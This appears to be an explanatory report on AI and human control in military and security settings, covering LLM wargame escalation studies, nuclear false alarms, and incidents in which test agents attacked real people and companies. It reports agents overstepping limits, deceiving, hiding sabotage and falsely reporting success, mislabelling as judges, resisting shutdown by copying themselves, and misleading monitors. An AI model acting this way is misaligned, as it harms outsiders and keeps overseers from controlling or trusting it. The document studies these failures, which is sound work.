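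The model leaves out most of what matters in a real conflict. Forces run out of missiles long before they reach 56,000 times their starting level. Escalation also tends to happen in steps, for example from a warning to a shot, and each side may misjudge what the other has done. Leaders can become more cautious as the danger grows, or less cautious if they think they are about to lose. The model also assumes a first move, which the threat of a strong response may prevent. Nobody has measured k for real armed forces, so the calculation can't be used to estimate how likely a flash war is.

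### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have looked for similar spirals by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulated crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of the same model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran ten games for each combination, 150 in total.

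All five models escalated to some extent, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the course of the games. Countries kept building up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. In some runs, the researchers' measure of escalation jumped by more than 50% in a single turn. Nuclear use was rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, for which it made up about 7% of actions. That model once justified a nuclear attack partly with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose nuclear use, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat it made up at most 0.21% of actions.

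Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

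Nuclear weapons played a much larger part in these games. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, intended for the battlefield, and 76% reached threats to use strategic ones against the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and the opponent wasn't told it was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets in the disputed area.

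Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing and whether they faced a deadline. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they appeared in, but the result is still worrying for military use, where time is often short.

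The rules rewarded escalation, which is a good reason not to take the 95% figure at face value. The side that made the stronger move gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both players chose all-out war in the same turn. A model trying simply to win would therefore have had good reason to use nuclear weapons. The descriptions of the leaders may also have mattered, since one was an unpredictable risk-taker.

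A newer test without an opponent produced much less nuclear use than Payne's. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and every model chose actual use in less than 2%. The back-and-forth with an opponent might explain the difference, which would support the idea that tests of a single system miss the danger. But the two studies also used different model versions, scenarios and rules, so they can't settle the question.

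Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was also higher when the model advised North Korea (31%) than when it advised the United States (10%), although some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

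The framing and language of a question can change how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game in which only one of two countries had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

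These games don't show how a military system would behave in a real crisis, because an armed force would probably adapt the model, give it real intelligence reports and have officers review its advice. They also don't test the speed that defines a flash war, because the game waits for each model to finish its move. Few include people for comparison, although one US–China wargame found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The more reliable finding is that the models' choices are unstable. A developer who sees a model show restraint in one test has little assurance that it will do so with a deadline, a different opponent or a differently worded question.

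### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Nuclear warning is the hardest case for automation. A long-range missile can cross between continents in about half an hour, so leaders have a strong reason to speed up their response, but they can't call back a missile launched by mistake. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known example in support of human control is from 1983, when an officer in a Soviet bunker correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

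Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow that received warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite, the sun and an American missile base were in line, and high clouds above the base reflected light into the satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle partly to keep out stray sunlight, but that night it made the reflection much stronger.

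Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that the ground radars had not detected anything. Much of this reasoning relied on knowledge of the world that the satellite's computer did not have. It could only detect that the light looked like a missile's exhaust.

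An automated system that launched on satellite warnings alone would have started a nuclear war because of sunlight on clouds. One that also required confirmation from ground radar would not have launched. The second system is better, but it would still depend on its designers having thought of the right condition beforehand, whereas Petrov could doubt the warning without knowing what had caused it.

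It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war, as people often say. He could not launch missiles himself and had at least three levels of command above him. Some specialists argue that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before firing. But Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, thought Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had been told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes to decide.

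Defense One (2015) compared the incident with the flash crash and called a person in the decision process a "human circuit breaker". *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs an American case in which people were much slower to stop the escalation. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. A duty officer soon ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

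Officers at the headquarters could see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, but ending the alert still took more than half an hour. A faulty 47-cent computer chip had caused the alert by putting the number 2 into messages about incoming missiles. Three days later the same fault returned, and the headquarters sent the crews to their aircraft again. The officers were following procedures based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. The first steps in those procedures were reversible, and the bombers never took off.

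### Whether automation can buy time

Supporters of automation can point to both cases. The Soviet Union had built the satellites to extend its leaders' warning time from the 15 minutes at most that ground radars offered to perhaps 30. After the false alarm, it apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings in both at once. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. In the American case, a program that compared the displays with the original sensor data could have flagged the contradiction within seconds.

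These are real advantages, and AI could extend them by checking many kinds of sensor data against each other. But an attack is so unlikely that a large share of alarms would be false even with a very good warning system. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a system that always detects real attacks also produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years, the system would produce an average of one real alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If better software made false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance would still be only about 50%. These figures are invented, and an attack would be more likely in a severe political crisis, but no responsible leader would want to launch nuclear weapons on a 50% chance that an alarm was real.

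The danger therefore depends largely on what the software is allowed to do. A mistake by software that helps officers check a warning may delay them by a few minutes. The same mistake could start a war if the software can launch missiles, and the other side's automated forces might respond before anyone discovered that the original alarm was false.

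## AI agents that go beyond their instructions to finish a task

An AI agent can overstep its authority even without a malfunction or enemy provocation. If it can't achieve its goal in the obvious way, it may use means that its operators never authorised. This failure is the closest to the popular image of runaway AI, although its best-known example never happened.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

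In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone sent to find and destroy air-defence missiles. A human operator had to approve each attack. According to the society's summary, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2023), training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the missiles, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. DroneXL (2023) quoted Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". After further training taught it not to kill the operator, he said, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

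No such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the society added a correction, which Vice and the defence news site The War Zone also published. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to PolitiFact. Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible and said nobody would need to run the experiment to see that.

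The story is therefore not evidence about real drones, but it illustrates a real problem with setting goals. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are 20 sites, and the operator forbids 5 of the attacks. Obeying the operator earns 150 points, and killing the operator earns 200. If the designers subtract 100 points for killing the operator, that plan earns only 100, but cutting the communication link still earns 200. They can penalize that too, but they have to think of each loophole before the drone finds it. The underlying fault is that every veto lowers the drone's score. If the drone also earned 10 points for each veto it respected, it would gain nothing by silencing the operator.

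The thought experiment assumes that a drone could work out where the vetoes came from and plan around them, which is the difficult part. By 2026, agents built on language models were making similarly elaborate plans on computer networks.

### How a blocked task leads to unauthorised actions

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a practice task, a program scores the result, and the training process makes the behavior that earned a high score more likely. The score usually depends on the result, not on how the model reached it. If the program checks only whether software passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests gets the same score as one that repairs the software. Researchers call this reward hacking. The problem is worse when a practice task is broken and has no honest solution, because only cheating earns a reward.

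When somebody later gives the trained agent a real task, the approved route may be blocked because a computer is offline, a permission is missing or the task is impossible as written. The agent has tools, many hours to work and a trained tendency to keep trying, so it looks for another route. Its operators would have forbidden some of the routes it finds if they had thought of them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides direct evidence for the first part of this account. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training after a model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that had no reviewer. In April, the company froze changes to its practice environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

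Anthropic's researchers also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with the program that scored it. Anthropic later reported that in one scenario the model attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so.

This supports the idea that rewarding cheating can produce much broader misconduct, but it doesn't fully explain the real incidents. Anthropic searched its training records for the kind of self-serving reasoning seen in those incidents and found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of practice episodes. If training were steadily rewarding this reasoning, the rate would be expected to rise during training, but it did not. Anthropic found no single root cause.

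### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found the most striking case during a routine evaluation. To test how well agents could carry out a cyberattack, AISI asked them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models.

The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. Both choices were common in tests of a model's maximum ability. Nobody told the agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

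In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, accounted for 17. The other two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found two developers who matched only by coincidence. It wrongly concluded that compromising one developer's software would get it into the simulated network.

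The agent kept trying for 34 hours. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented identities to vouch for its code, and messaged real people to persuade them to accept it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered its earlier work to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

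The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

By the standard proposed in Eurasia Review, these were unauthorised actions that people contained, not a failed intervention, because no agent continued after someone ordered it to stop. Detection was the weak point because AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the test as it ran. An agent could therefore act against strangers for more than a day before anyone knew.

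AISI attributed this behavior to the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, and open internet access, which gave the agent somewhere else to look. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the intended limits. That mistake only partly explains the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

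AISI later recreated the test in simulation to investigate the model's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers rewrote the summary of the agent's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

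The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Newer models don't necessarily behave better, since a separate test, reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

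### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents involving six of those runs.

In September, Anthropic published a much fuller assessment. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude. The wider search found no other incident as serious as the four, which involved seven runs and four models in total.

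All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems the model could attack. As in the British test, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

The incidents began in different ways:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use, hoping that its simulated target would install it. Fifteen outside systems did so. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages in isolation, but one leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.
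- Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve its exercise and found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs. In the worst of them, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system nearby. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
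- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

The Opus 4.6 case shows how a blocked task can lead to harm, because the agent had tried to quit safely and could not. Anthropic tested this on the internal research model by replaying its run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty. The model abandoned the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

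The deleted account fits the definition of runaway AI better than anything in the British test. Opus 4.7 took a consequential action against a real company without authorisation, and nobody stopped it in time because nobody knew about it. But the run had not permanently escaped human control, and an operator who was watching could have ended it.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that reading in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model wrote. It identified two kinds of misalignment, which were biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

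Part of the case for biased reasoning is a comparison between the original agent and fresh copies of the same model, Mythos 5. Researchers showed the copies the same evidence the agent had seen, one piece at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but usually did not once it was pursuing a plan.

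Other experiments replayed the run from chosen points with small changes. Adding evidence that the target was real, shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It carried on in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. It stopped using its original route only when told bluntly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated version of the same route in 22% of replays.

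Warnings also worked better when they were recent. A reminder to leave other systems alone made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. This might help explain why AISI's changes to the summary had so little effect, although the two teams used different incidents and wording.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged permission, and it almost never checked. Proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

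Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was deliberately dishonest. When the company tried to read the model's internal activity, it found weak signs of doubts that did not appear in the model's written reasoning, but it considers those results inconclusive.

### Experiments in simulated workplaces

The real incidents all came from cyberattack exercises. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehavior in more ordinary work. They put models from six developers into simulated workplaces and ran each main scenario 20 times per model. Some agents produced reasoning that objected to their task and then worked against it, rather than overstepping to finish it.

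In one scenario, an agent helps a fictional research team at an AI company. The team plans to remove part of a model's internal workings. The agent objects that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent, but the managers overrule it. In one run, the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros so that the procedure did nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

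Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, for instance by putting the experiment on hold and telling the team. An open hold is much easier to correct, but the agent has still overridden its operators' decision.

Another scenario involved the founder of a failing company who wanted to hide a payment to himself. Some models helped him, including DeepSeek V4, which tampered with company records in all 20 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Helping a dishonest user is misuse rather than runaway behaviour, but some agents acted against the founder instead. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent information from his laptop to a lawyer and then warned investors, even though he had told it to stop taking actions. The warning may have been justified,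 but an agent that wrongly suspected fraud could have done the same.

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models, a job that developers increasingly give to AI. The judges read transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to record whether the model had complied. When the researchers said that a truthful label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 16.7% on the same transcripts. Some judges gave false labels even when they could decline to answer. A company that relies on one model to report another's misconduct could therefore fail to learn of it.

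These rates do not measure how often models misbehave at work, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models. A low score may only mean that they did not find a scenario that makes that model fail. A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation, though it hid its interference almost as often in the other eight.

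Another AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company. The two results are compatible. Sabotage seems uncommon across models and situations, but one model did it repeatedly in a situation designed to provoke it.

### Containment failure or misalignment

Many people in the industry would blame the real incidents on poor containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called Anthropic's cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because one partner had built all the exercises. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the exercises as intended. After the British incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both said the test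 conditions did not reflect normal use, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reported.

Better isolation is only part of the answer, but it would have protected every outsider involved and is probably the quickest remedy. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

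But an open connection explains how an agent could reach strangers, not why it attacked them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs in the British test. It also had internet access in the other 34 runs but took no such actions. Behaviour also varies between models. When Anthropic replayed the British incident from a particular moment, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

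Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably made the model worse. In a later experiment, a version with more such practice showed less biased reasoning than the released model. If training can change the behaviour while the connection stays open, containment cannot be the whole explanation.

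The suggestion that the agents thought they were in a fictional setting is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had wrongly told the models in their instructions that they were offline, and much of what they saw was simulated. AISI says it cannot be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic's later replications have the same problem, because whenever its newest models did something harmful in them, the models had first written, correctly, that the environment was fake.

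The defence doesn't cover every case, since Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent in the British test wrote that the website it was using was "genuinely real". The agent then apparently concluded that the people on the website were part of the exercise. Even a sincere mistake would not settle the matter. A guard who mistakes a real alarm for a drill and shoots a stranger has still done harm, and his employer would want to know why he didn't check.

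Mistaken reasoning of this kind can also mislead the systems that supervise an agent. In the September case, one of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the model's written claims that everything was simulated as true. When researchers hid that reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, the figure rose to about 50%.

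Nothing in these accounts shows an agent trying to get free of people for its own sake. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases, and AISI says no agent in its test tried to break out of the isolated environment. The deception in that test served the task. Simulations have produced signs of self-preservation. In one scenario written by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a shutdown order, copied its memory files to a public site, and kept a secret copy after its operator told it to remove the backup. They built the scenario to look for such behaviour, so it shows that a model can act this way under pressure but gives little evidence of how readily it would.

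The real incidents provide little support for fears of a machine rebellion. But an agent can still harm the people whose systems it attacks, for example by deleting a user's account, even when its only goal is to finish an exercise.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

The published figures give very different rates depending on the denominator. Unauthorised actions occurred in about 21% of Mythos 5's runs in the British test and about 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven of its bad runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million.

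None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. The Hacker News pointed out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. AISI's runs were also not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. Most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack an outsider, and Anthropic's searches relied largely on automated review, which could have missed cases.

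Simulations come closer to measuring what an agent does once the opportunity exists. In Anthropic's version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The improvement is also uncertain, because AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

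Cyber exercises are especially likely to show agents overstepping their instructions, because the task is to break into something. But in a set of simulated coding and data jobs that could only be finished by crossing a clear boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the tendency isn't limited to hacking tasks, at least in simulation.

A few cases have come from everyday use. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports that an agent in Australia, asked to book a place in an early gym class, hacked into the gym's system and removed somebody else's booking. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior", because the agent grants the user's wish in an unexpected way. Lynch and colleagues cite another agent, known as MJ Rathbun, which published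 a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. These cases show that agents overstep their instructions outside laboratories, but the handful that reach the news can't be used to calculate how often this happens.

How often agents break rules to finish tasks in ordinary use depends on how often they meet a blocked task with a forbidden workaround, and how often they then use it. Suppose people give agents 10 million tasks a day, one task in a million presents such an opportunity, and agents take it 30% of the time. That would mean three incidents a day. If one task in a thousand presented the opportunity, there would be 3,000. The 30% is close to what Anthropic measured for its newest models, but the other figures are invented. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its simulations arise in real deployments, and these tests do not measure how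 often they would arise in a military network.

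## Human approval without real control

An officer who receives a new target every minute can approve all of them without judging any. The software makes a recommendation and the officer formally decides, but the officer has no real chance to decide differently. This failure can occur even when the software works correctly and stays within its instructions.

Speed, volume and opacity can each leave a human approver without real control. An air-defence crew may have only seconds before a missile arrives. A planning staff may have weeks, but thousands of targets to review. A system may also show a target as a symbol on a map without showing where the information came from or how old it is. Extra time doesn't help much in that case.

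A simple formula shows how much the reviewers matter. If a system proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, the number of mistaken attacks is

N × e × (1 − c)

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 targets, an error rate of 5% and reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, there would be 10 mistaken attacks. If haste cuts the share they catch to 10%, there would be 45, and if the faster process also lets the force attack 4,000 targets, there would be 180. With an error rate of 1%, however, even the hurried reviewers would let through only 9 mistakes in 1,000 targets, one fewer than the careful reviewers would at 5%. In a war nobody knows the error rate beforehand, which is one reason to have reviewers.

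### Whether this counts as runaway AI

Under the operational standard proposed in Eurasia Review, control fails when accountable people cannot block, halt or contain an action that goes beyond what the system is authorised to do.

There is a good case that careless approval does not meet this standard. Software that only recommends targets does not exceed its authority by recommending one, and the attack goes ahead only if an authorized person, who could refuse, approves it. Officers who approve targets without reading the files have neglected their duty, and blaming a runaway machine would give them an excuse. People signed papers without reading them long before computers existed, so a definition that covered every careless signature would have little to do with AI.

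The opposing argument is that commanders authorise attacks on military targets, not on whatever appears in a list. An attack on a family's house therefore goes beyond their orders, even if an officer approved it believing the house was a command post. The officer could have blocked the attack only if something had suggested that the target was wrong. The officer had a veto but lacked the information that Wiener thought people also need to prevent a disaster.

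Both arguments are partly right, because people can lose control of an operation without any AI system running away. If the officer had the time and information to check the target but didn't, the failure was negligence. If the arrangement gave nobody a chance to check, the people in charge had lost control, even though the software did only what they had asked.

### Experiments on automation bias

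Automation bias takes two forms. People may follow a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because it gave no warning (an error of omission). They can also trust a machine too little, which is called "algorithm aversion". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

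For an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

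Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

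Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm deferring does.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of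 about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response makes sense if the description is true, but it suggests that even well-trained people could make mistakes if somebody misinforms them about what a system can do. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they could not prove it.

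They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrusted the AI far more often than they overtrusted it. This conclusion looks doubtful. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The 45% therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a correct answer doesn't show distrust.

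In both experiments, volunteers had nothing at stake and judged ten pictures with an adviser they had never used. Officers get used to the systems they work with, which may make them less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reliable system may therefore make its users worse at catching its rare mistakes. The West Point study also measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how often officers miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

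### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel's military has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. It is less clear how carefully officers checked the results. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) repeats this claim without a source. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think those reports were probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

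If that is correct, people made the central decision, but for a whole list at once. Suppose, for illustration, that commanders approve everyone a system rates as 90% likely to be a combatant, and that the ratings are accurate. Among 1,000 people on the list, about 100 would not be combatants. The commanders would have accepted those errors in advance without considering any of the 100 individually. This would be a deliberate policy rather than runaway AI, and it could kill more people than many malfunctions.

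The American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan strikes in one program. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using it needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. The White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but officers did not have to approve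 them that quickly because the military had been compiling its list of fixed targets for decades.

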